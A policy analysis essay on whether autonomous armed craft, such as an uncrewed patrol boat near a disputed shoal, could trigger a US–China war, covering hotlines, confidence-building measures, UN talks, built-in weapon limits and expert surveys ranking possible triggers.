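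It is also hard to know in advance whether an action is major. Firing one missile from one boat may look like a small tactical event, but it could kill thirty sailors. At the shoal, a promise that a person would approve every attack on a crewed ship or aircraft would be much more useful. It would still allow automatic guns to shoot down missiles, though a gun that mistook a crewed helicopter for a missile would accidentally break the promise.

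### The Cold War comparison

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September promises as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She argues that the promises are not arms control, because they limit nobody's weapons and include no way to enforce or verify them. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted many confidence-building measures, and Lonergan thinks their experience is instructive, although the politics and technology have changed.

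The record of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, is fairly encouraging. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, and US carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The message arrived in time to explain a movement of forces that might have looked threatening. However, it was easier to believe than an American explanation for the deaths of Chinese sailors would be, because the Soviet Union was not responsible for the attack.

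The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea also had two advantages that are missing today. The Soviet navy operated around the world, so Moscow wanted the freedom to sail near other countries' coasts as much as Washington did. Each side could also see whether the other's ships were obeying the rules, but nobody can tell what an autonomous patrol boat's software will do by looking at the boat.

### Why China distrusts rules for safe encounters

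Rules for how an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate should pass each other near a disputed shoal assume that the destroyer is allowed to be there. China disputes this in many such places, so the rules can look like permission for American patrols. Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) reported that after the May 2026 maritime talks, the Chinese navy objected to actions against China's sovereignty "under the pretext of freedom of navigation and overflight", and to close-in reconnaissance. The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reported that the navy had also criticised American patrols after the November 2025 talks, even though officers there had reviewed real encounters together to make future ones safer.

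China may also benefit if encounters with US forces seem dangerous. Shugart thinks Chinese officials deliberately raise the perceived risk to discourage US operations near their coast. An admiral who worries about a collision may send fewer ships, and a dependable hotline would reduce that worry. This reasoning is weaker for uncrewed boats, because a commander worries less about losing one. If Beijing can't deter the US from sending them, it has more reason to accept rules about how they operate.

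Verification is another obstacle. According to CNAS, Chinese officials tend to think that inspections favour the stronger country, and some Chinese experts believe the United States misused them against the Soviet Union. American negotiators usually hope that verification will create trust, while their Chinese counterparts tend to want trust established first.

But in 2026, according to Kommersant, China itself proposed the crisis memorandum and is keen to have it, while American agencies argue over its scope. Chinese doctrine about "war control" also gives the leadership its own reason to want a working line to Washington. China seems to dislike any arrangement that makes American patrols more comfortable, but that objection applies less to a line between commanders than to a code of conduct.

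### Proposals for craft with no crew

Shugart's least demanding proposal requires nothing from China. The United States would declare, preferably together with allies such as Japan and the Philippines, that it will apply the 2014 and 2015 rules to its own uncrewed craft. The patrol boat near the shoal would then keep its distance and follow the same rules as a crewed ship. The Chinese captain would have a better idea of what to expect but could still jam the boat. Shugart warns that China might grow more suspicious if Washington wrote the rules first.

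The two countries could next amend the existing agreements to include uncrewed craft. They could then negotiate radio frequencies for contacting the crafts' operators, a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors or jam control links, and a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft. The radio frequencies would be the most useful of these in the minutes before a shot, because the Chinese captain could speak to the boat's operator in San Diego, an option that players in the earlier drone wargame did not have.

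Shugart also suggests a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue". If the boat stopped responding to commands and headed for the destroyer, the US Navy could broadcast a warning, and the Chinese captain could steer away or disable the boat. Such a warning is more believable than a later excuse, because the Navy would be inviting China to sink or capture an American vessel. The Navy might hesitate to send one for the same reason, and the warning works only if operators notice the problem before the boat fires. They may have little time, since the whole episode in which the drone boat capsized its towboat in the California harbour took three minutes.

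Zones where uncrewed craft must sail unarmed would help even if no one noticed that something had gone wrong, since an unarmed boat can ram a ship but can't launch a missile at it. Shugart doubts that the two countries would agree on permanent zones and suggests that either could announce one when tension rises. China and India set a rough precedent on land when they agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border. When their troops clashed there in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs. Soldiers still died, but CNAS thinks more would have died without the agreements. Some Indians believe both countries now regularly violate them.

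Another advantage of an unarmed zone is that outsiders can partly check it. CNAS sorts possible rules by whether the other side could see a violation. A navy can observe where a boat is, how it moves, what lights it shows, what it broadcasts and sometimes whether it carries weapons. But it can't see whether a person or a program is steering, or what the boat will do if another ship comes too close. The Shenzhen understanding about human involvement is therefore among the hardest promises to verify, while a rule to keep armed boats 30 kilometres from a shoal is among the easier ones, as long as the missiles aren't hidden below deck.

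The obvious weakness of Shugart's package is that either country could suspend everything in it except the nuclear ban at any time. After CNAS tested the measures in a tabletop exercise, Shugart concluded that they might do little in a full-blown crisis, because governments that can easily accept losing a drone may want to use drones aggressively. The measures would mainly make a crisis less likely to start.

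Horowitz and Scharre made the broader case for measures of this kind in a 2021 CNAS study, citing the 1972 agreement as one precedent. The idea is now called an autonomous incidents agreement. In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn argues for one because states need to settle who is responsible when an autonomous system causes an incident, and because they need a protocol for skirmishes with each other.

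Near the shoal, such a protocol might require the Americans to acknowledge the boat as theirs within an hour, move their other boats back and preserve its logs, and require the Chinese to hold their position. Acknowledging the boat would settle whose it was, though it would not prove that nobody had ordered the shot. A government that had meant to attack would also find it awkward to withdraw its forces straight afterwards.

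Few people have worked out the details of confidence-building measures for autonomous systems. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an agreement was feasible. At the end of a one-day workshop, one participant guessed that the group had spent more hours on them that day than everyone else ever had. Horowitz has since called confidence-building measures "not a panacea", but thinks they may suit a danger that both governments want to avoid.

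*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, contains newer proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who had both taken part in an unofficial US–China dialogue on the subject that began in 2019. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would also protect energy, finance and health care.

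These limits would help at the shoal only if the fighting spread to computer networks, which might happen quickly. Jiang's other two ideas apply more directly. One is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the phrase for very different practices. The Shenzhen understanding badly needs a definition like this.

Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to tell the other government that an action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most valuable, because an officer could honestly send it within minutes, before knowing why the boat had fired and without waiting for the top leadership to agree on an explanation. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

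### The United Nations talks

A treaty binding every country would come too late for the present boats. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and can't comply with the laws of war. That year is nearly over, and no such treaty exists. The Geneva negotiations proceed by consensus, so any participant can block a text, and in September the American and Russian delegations removed some of the firmer language. The parties to the parent treaty on conventional weapons were due to consider the results in November.

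*US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, conceded at the end of June that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, and hoped the United States and China would take it up. At sea, one threshold might be a patrol boat that picks crewed ships as targets without human supervision. Even a treaty might not cover such a boat, since the ban China has proposed would exempt any weapon that obeys a recall order.

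### Limits built into the weapon

Engineers can build some limits into a boat without a rival's agreement. Directive 3000.09 already requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.

A geographic limit could keep the boat's missiles locked whenever it is within 30 kilometres of the shoal. This only works if the boat knows where it is, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation or feed the boat a false position. A cautious design would lock the missiles whenever the boat's instruments gave conflicting positions, but China could then disarm the boat by jamming its navigation. Boats that go home when they lose contact have the same weakness.

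With a time-out, permission to fire expires unless someone renews it. Suppose an armed boat's permission lasts six hours, an operator renews it at 6 a.m. and jamming cuts the link at 7. The boat may still fire until noon. If permission lasts only five minutes, a human is almost back in the loop, but the boat becomes useless as a weapon soon after the link fails. The length of the time-out is therefore a better guide to the boat's autonomy than its label.

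An operator can recall a weapon only if the communications link to it is working at the time. Some missiles can receive new orders in flight, but one travelling at 900 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in 80 seconds. Even on the *Gettysburg*, almost five minutes passed without an order to hold fire. An operator is much more likely to be able to recall the other boats than to stop the first missile.

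A simpler safeguard would make every boat hold fire after one shot until a person releases it. This would keep one mistake from becoming a salvo, though it would not save the ship under attack. It would help less if a hundred boats shared a fault, because each could still fire once. To prevent that, the first shot would have to lock the whole group, including any boat that had lost contact with the others.

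These limits make a clash less likely, but they do little to reassure China, because a Chinese captain cannot see them from the bridge and a software update could remove them overnight.

### Minutes for a clash, hours for a call

The table shows one incident, in which the patrol boat fires from 20 kilometres away. Only the flight time is calculated, and the other entries are rough guesses.

| Time after the shot | What is probably happening | What could still stop it |
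|---|---|---|
| Before it | Boat and destroyer draw closer | Unarmed zone, agreed radio frequency, "gone rogue" warning |
| 80 seconds | The missile arrives | The destroyer's own defences |
| 2 to 10 minutes | The destroyer fires back and nearby craft may join in | Automatic hold after one shot, radio call between the two crews or operators |
| 10 minutes to 2 hours | Fleet headquarters learn of the clash and send orders | Commanders who move their ships apart, a military AI hotline |
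| 2 to 24 hours | Leaders meet their advisers | The leaders' hotline, if somebody answers |
| Days | Reinforcements arrive and the public learns the names of the dead | Envoys, shared logs, compensation |

No hotline can affect the first ten minutes of a clash. If the destroyer's captain returns fire at once, or if other armed boats join in automatically, the outcome of that stage depends on orders and software written weeks earlier. Encounter rules make a clash less likely, but they help little once a missile has been launched.

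A call could be valuable a few hours later, when leaders would be deciding whether to bomb a base or send a carrier. Such operations take time to prepare, so even if Chinese officials took half a day to respond, as their past behavior suggests they might, the two sides could still talk before the largest decisions. They probably could not if the response took several days.

A government can sometimes get a message to its rival even if no one answers the hotline. In October 1962, letters between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so Khrushchev had his final offer read out on the radio. If an autonomous boat fired without orders, an American president could say so publicly and pull the remaining boats back where Chinese radar could see them leave. Lawyers and admirals would dislike the president admitting fault before knowing all the facts, but waiting for the facts could take longer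 than the crisis allowed.

The earlier illustration, in which governments failed to contain 5 percent of armed replies, can show roughly how much each remedy might contribute. Suppose half of those failures happen in the first minutes and half over the following days. If the hotline reaches someone half the time, and half of those calls succeed, it prevents a quarter of the later failures, and the total falls from 5 to about 4.4 percent. If automatic holds on both sides' weapons prevent four in five of the early failures, they lower the total on their own from 5 to 3 percent.

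At machine speed the failure rate was 20 percent, and nearly all the extra failures would come in the first minutes. The same hotline would then lower the rate only to about 19.4 percent, lengthening the expected time between uncontained exchanges from 25 years to 26. The automatic holds would cut the rate to 6 percent and lengthen that time to about 83 years. These inputs are invented, but the difference between the remedies would remain even if the inputs changed a lot, because a phone call can't prevent a failure that happens before anyone dials. However, the holds work this well only if both navies install them, and neither could check that the other had.

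## How experts rank autonomous weapons among possible triggers

Besides autonomous weapons, the main possible triggers of a US–China war are an order from Beijing to invade or blockade Taiwan, a collision between crewed ships or aircraft, a cyberattack, and a false warning of a nuclear attack. Researchers often survey experts about the danger of a US–China conflict, but none of the four recent surveys discussed here included a question about uncrewed or autonomous craft as the cause. Any ranking therefore has to be pieced together from answers to other questions.

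### Machines that start a war and machines that make one cheaper

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak examined six ways that AI could cause a major war and found most of them unlikely. They studied AI in general, so their conclusion is only indirect evidence about the risk from an armed autonomous boat near a shoal. It also doesn't show how autonomous weapons rank among possible triggers, since even the most likely trigger may be improbable.

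The idea that machines might start a war by themselves has more support in "AI and the Decision to Go to War", a collection of 13 research articles. Its introduction, *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), describes two ways that AI could affect the decision to fight. Governments could in effect delegate the decision to automated defences, for example if autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles reacted to each other in volatile ways, or if software retaliated for a cyberattack. Or leaders could make the decision themselves but base it on a program's predictions and recommendations.

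Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in decisions about whether to fight "imminent and inevitable". This is compatible with the RAND verdict, though it sounds much more alarming, because AI could soon advise every government without causing a war. Erskine and Miller do not estimate how often it would cause one. They worry most that leaders will defer to a program because its output looks like careful judgement, and will feel less responsible for what follows. At the shoal, this would matter after the first shot, when an admiral had to decide whether to believe a program that predicted a Chinese attack.

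A war encouraged by cheap drones is a different danger, because leaders would start it on purpose. In a separate RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and other colleagues expect that large numbers of cheap uncrewed craft could gain a growing cost advantage over small numbers of expensive ones for some tasks. If that makes the likely losses from invading Taiwan look acceptable, Beijing may be more tempted to invade. But Taiwan can buy cheap drones too, which would increase China's losses during the crossing.

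The RAND dissertation that modelled two major powers in a confrontation over a third country suggests that the United States could reduce this temptation more by improving its chances of winning and making it cheaper to mobilise than by lowering the economic cost of fighting. The first two make its promise to defend the third country more credible. Even if cheap drones tempted China into a war, an order from Beijing would trigger it.

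### What the surveys asked

The Council on Foreign Relations surveys American officials, academics and other foreign policy specialists each year. *Conflicts to Watch in 2026* (Stares) reports the latest results, from November 2025. A month later, Lin, Hart and colleagues polled former US officials and China specialists for CSIS (*Surveying the Experts*, 2026). The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, surveyed a more international group, from 72 countries, and *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) describes what the respondents expect over ten years. The oldest of the four surveys is Kavanagh's *Expert survey* (2025) for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy.

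| Survey | Respondents and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stares | About 620 of 15,000, Nov 2025 | Will Chinese pressure on Taiwan cause a severe crisis involving the US in 2026? | "Moderate" likelihood, defined as an even chance |
| Stares | Same | Will Chinese aggression in the South China Sea lead to an armed confrontation involving the US in 2026? | "Low", defined as improbable to highly unlikely |
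| Lin and colleagues | 79, Dec 2025 | Where is the risk of Chinese military escalation, intentional or accidental, highest in 2026? | South China Sea 43%, Taiwan Strait 33% |
| Lin and colleagues | Same | Is the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years higher than a year ago? | Higher 41%, unchanged 35%, lower 24% |
| Aylward and colleagues | 447, Nov–Dec 2025 | Will China try to take Taiwan by force within ten years? | 70% agree |
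| Aylward and colleagues | Same | Will there be another world war within ten years? | More than 40% expect one |
| Kavanagh | 51 of 162, Jan 2025 | How likely is an invasion of Taiwan within five years, and what would follow? | Substantial disagreement about the US response |

The first two surveys rank Taiwan and the South China Sea in opposite order, but they asked different questions. The Council on Foreign Relations asked about a *crisis* over Taiwan, which could happen without any fighting, and an *armed confrontation* in the South China Sea. CSIS asked where China would escalate, which it could do by ramming a Philippine boat with no Americans present. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts chose the South China Sea partly because a clash there is less likely to become a high-intensity war.

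The Atlantic Council asked its respondents about the likely trigger of a world war, but the answers were places. Of those who expected such a war, 43 percent, or roughly one in six of all respondents, said it would start in Taiwan or the East or South China Sea. It is impossible to tell whether they imagined an invasion, a collision or a drone that misfired.

Ten of the 13 questions in the Defense Priorities survey start from the premise that China has invaded Taiwan. The survey gave experts no way to answer that a war was more likely to start with an accident at sea.

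The Council on Foreign Relations left technological change out of its survey. Stares writes that broad trends of this kind "could easily trigger violent conflict" but are too hard to judge over a single year. Respondents could add other concerns, and several proposed armed clashes over the Senkakus and in the Arctic. None of the six added concerns that the Council published was a drone incident. This is slight evidence that few respondents had one in mind, though a survey organised around places and political disputes was unlikely to prompt them to think of one.

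### An order from Beijing

An attack on Taiwan seems the most likely trigger, because experts can name who would order it and why. In three successive Atlantic Council surveys, the share of respondents who expected China to use force within a decade rose from 50 percent to 65 percent and then to 70 percent.

US officials are less worried about the near future and consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Their reasons include delays in China's military preparations, disruption from its anti-corruption campaigns, and Beijing's hope for a better result in Taiwan's 2028 election. If Taiwan's governing party wins again, China may consider force afterwards. These reasons all concern a decision that Chinese leaders would make over months or years, rather than a reaction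 to an incident involving a boat.

An invasion would not automatically bring in the United States. In a CSIS survey from late 2023, Lin, Hart and colleagues found that both American and Taiwanese experts were confident the United States would intervene in an invasion or a blockade, but less confident that it would in a quarantine. In *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*, Kavanagh (2025) reports substantial disagreement about how Washington would and should respond.

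Incidents and orders are also hard to separate. The German Marshall Fund (2026) asked contributors to a study to assess the costs of a minor conflict in which China quarantines Taiwan's ports after a series of deadly confrontations in the air and at sea. In that scenario, American warships escort merchant vessels through the zone without incident, and the United States and China avoid fighting each other despite the earlier deaths. The scenario was the study's premise, not a forecast.

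Sacks and Stares argue in *The Next Taiwan Crisis* that a conflict between China and Taiwan could begin with a dispute nearby, in the South or East China Sea or on the Korean Peninsula, and that planners should no longer assume China or Taiwan will set it off. An autonomous weapon might well play a part in such a dispute, but so might one of the far more numerous crewed coastguard ships.

### Collisions, cyberattacks and false alarms

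None of the four surveys has a question specifically about collisions between crewed craft. The record shows that these are dangerous but usually containable, because neither the fatal collision of 2001 nor the many risky intercepts since then led to an exchange of fire. For now, crewed encounters are probably more likely than uncrewed ones to cause an accidental death, because they are far more common.

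The Council on Foreign Relations' respondents gave a highly disruptive, AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure in the United States an even chance of happening in 2026, the same rating as a Taiwan crisis. But the attacker in that question could be any country or criminal group, and the question covers only the attack, not whether it would lead to war. Governments have usually had days or weeks to work out who was behind a cyberattack, and they can retaliate in kind without killing anyone.

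An attack on military software is more worrying. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, warns that disrupting or manipulating military AI could undermine strategic stability, and notes that few researchers have examined this. If somebody hacked the patrol boat and made it fire, the event would be both a cyberattack and an autonomous weapon incident, and a ranking that lists them separately would have to count it twice or choose one category.

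A false nuclear warning is probably the least likely of these triggers and easily the worst. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system mistook sunlight glinting off clouds for incoming American missiles. The World Economic Forum (2018) recounts how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In Digi24's Romanian news report *„Cine câștigă în domeniul IA, câștigă totul”*, Georgia Cole of Chatham House, a London research institute, describes a modern version in which AI wrongly detects signs of a nuclear attack and a leader authorises retaliation.

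The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* draws on interviews, a workshop and invented scenarios. It concludes that the target, the physical damage and the casualties drive escalation, whether or not the weapon uses AI, although AI's speed and opacity leave more room for mistakes. By that reasoning, autonomous weapons rank higher as a trigger only if they make deadly attacks more frequent or the response harder to control.

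### A rough comparison in numbers

If there is a one-in-five chance that China attacks Taiwan in the next ten years, and the United States fights in half of those cases, the chance of a US–China war over Taiwan is about 1 percent a year. The Atlantic Council's respondents seem to think an attack is far more likely than that one-in-five chance.

In the earlier illustration, uncrewed craft led to 0.01 uncontained exchanges a year, which is also a risk of about 1 percent a year. But most uncrewed craft are unarmed or have a person choosing their targets. If autonomous weapons caused one in ten of those exchanges, the risk from them would be 0.1 percent a year, a tenth of the risk from Taiwan.

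The order reverses in the machine-speed case, where the earlier figure was 0.04 exchanges a year. Automated weapons would be involved in nearly all of these exchanges, so their risk would be about four times that from an attack on Taiwan. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate how the ranking depends on whether both governments let weapons near each other's forces fire without a person's approval. Neither has publicly done so in peacetime, apart from close-in defences.

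### People who see more danger

Elon Musk gave the boldest ranking when he warned that the race for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, as the World Economic Forum reported. But he was describing a competition between countries, which could end in a deliberate attack without any weapon misfiring.

RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. If one country seemed close to having it, the other might fear "wonder weapons" that could overwhelm its defences. The paper also lists dangers that neither country can manage alone, including autonomous agents that set off crises. It argues that both governments have strong reasons to avoid an unwanted war, and so to cooperate.

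The Chinese warnings about American drones in Philippine hands and about Japan shooting down Chinese drones concern situations more like the incident at the shoal. Neither warning included a probability or a comparison with other triggers. Both also served China's interests, since China wants fewer American drones near its coast and wanted Japan to leave Chinese drones alone, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants its rivals to fear than of how likely it thinks a war is.

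### How much weight these judgements deserve

Even experts who know a great deal about Chinese politics have no base rate for a US–China war, meaning no record of how often similar situations have led to war. Weather forecasters learn how far to trust themselves by checking a few hundred forecasts against the next day's weather, but nobody can do this for US–China wars, because there has been only one.

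The percentages are the share of respondents who expect an event, not the probability that it will happen. If 70 percent of respondents thought the chance of an attack on Taiwan was 60 percent, and the others thought it was 20 percent, then 70 percent would expect an attack, but the average estimate would be 48 percent.

The Council on Foreign Relations' scale is even coarser. Its respondents rated 20 of the 30 contingencies as moderately likely and eight as highly likely. If those ratings are taken literally, at least 14 of the 30 should happen within the year. But respondents may have used "moderate" to mean something like "worth worrying about", in which case an even chance of a Taiwan crisis is too high an estimate.

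News reports can inflate the danger further. The Taipei Times (2025) wrote that the previous year's survey, which had 680 responses, found a "moderate" likelihood of a cross-strait *war*, but respondents had rated the likelihood of a severe crisis. No crisis on that scale seems to have occurred in 2025 or so far in 2026. Two years without one would be unremarkable even if the chance of a crisis had been 50 percent each year, because that would happen a quarter of the time. The Council has listed a US–China crisis over Taiwan in its top tier since the survey that the Taipei Times (2021) reported, so a high rating can last for years without a war.

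The forecasts in the CSIS survey from late 2023 are harder to score. About 67 percent of the American experts surveyed and 57 percent of the Taiwanese experts thought a Taiwan Strait crisis was likely in 2024. China held large exercises around the island that year, which some people would call a crisis, but there was no fighting.

The agreement among the surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because the respondents probably read the same reports and know each other. Three of the four surveys drew on specialists in the United States, and only about 4 percent of those the Council contacted replied. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, thinks many observers overstate the danger because the idea of an invasion by 2027 has been so widely repeated. Only one of the Atlantic Council's respondents named Korea as the starting point of a world war, and Markus Garlauskas,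 a former US intelligence officer for North Korea, thinks the group underestimated that risk.

Writing about AI may have a similar bias. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that most of it focuses more on risks, including flash wars, than on how better information could help governments bargain.

Vivid stories can mislead even professional forecasters. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and asked a second group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations was. The second group gave the higher estimate, although an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A story about an autonomous patrol boat that misreads a destroyer, fires and starts a war can mislead in the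 same way, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described.

Vividness can raise the ranking of other triggers too. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait is at least as easy to imagine as a faulty autonomous boat, and it has featured in many more wargames and films. Experts may also overlook an autonomous weapon incident because there has never been a famous one. The absence of such an incident from the surveys is therefore poor evidence that it ranks low.

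A better survey would start with one defined outcome, such as US and Chinese forces killing at least ten of each other's personnel by 2030. Each expert would estimate its probability, then divide that probability among an order to attack Taiwan, a clash that begins with an ally, a collision of crewed craft, an autonomous weapon that fires without orders, and anything else. Leaving the autonomous weapon off the list for half the experts would show how much naming it changes their answers. Chinese experts should take part too, because American respondents can only guess how China's leaders would react to the deaths of thirty sailors.
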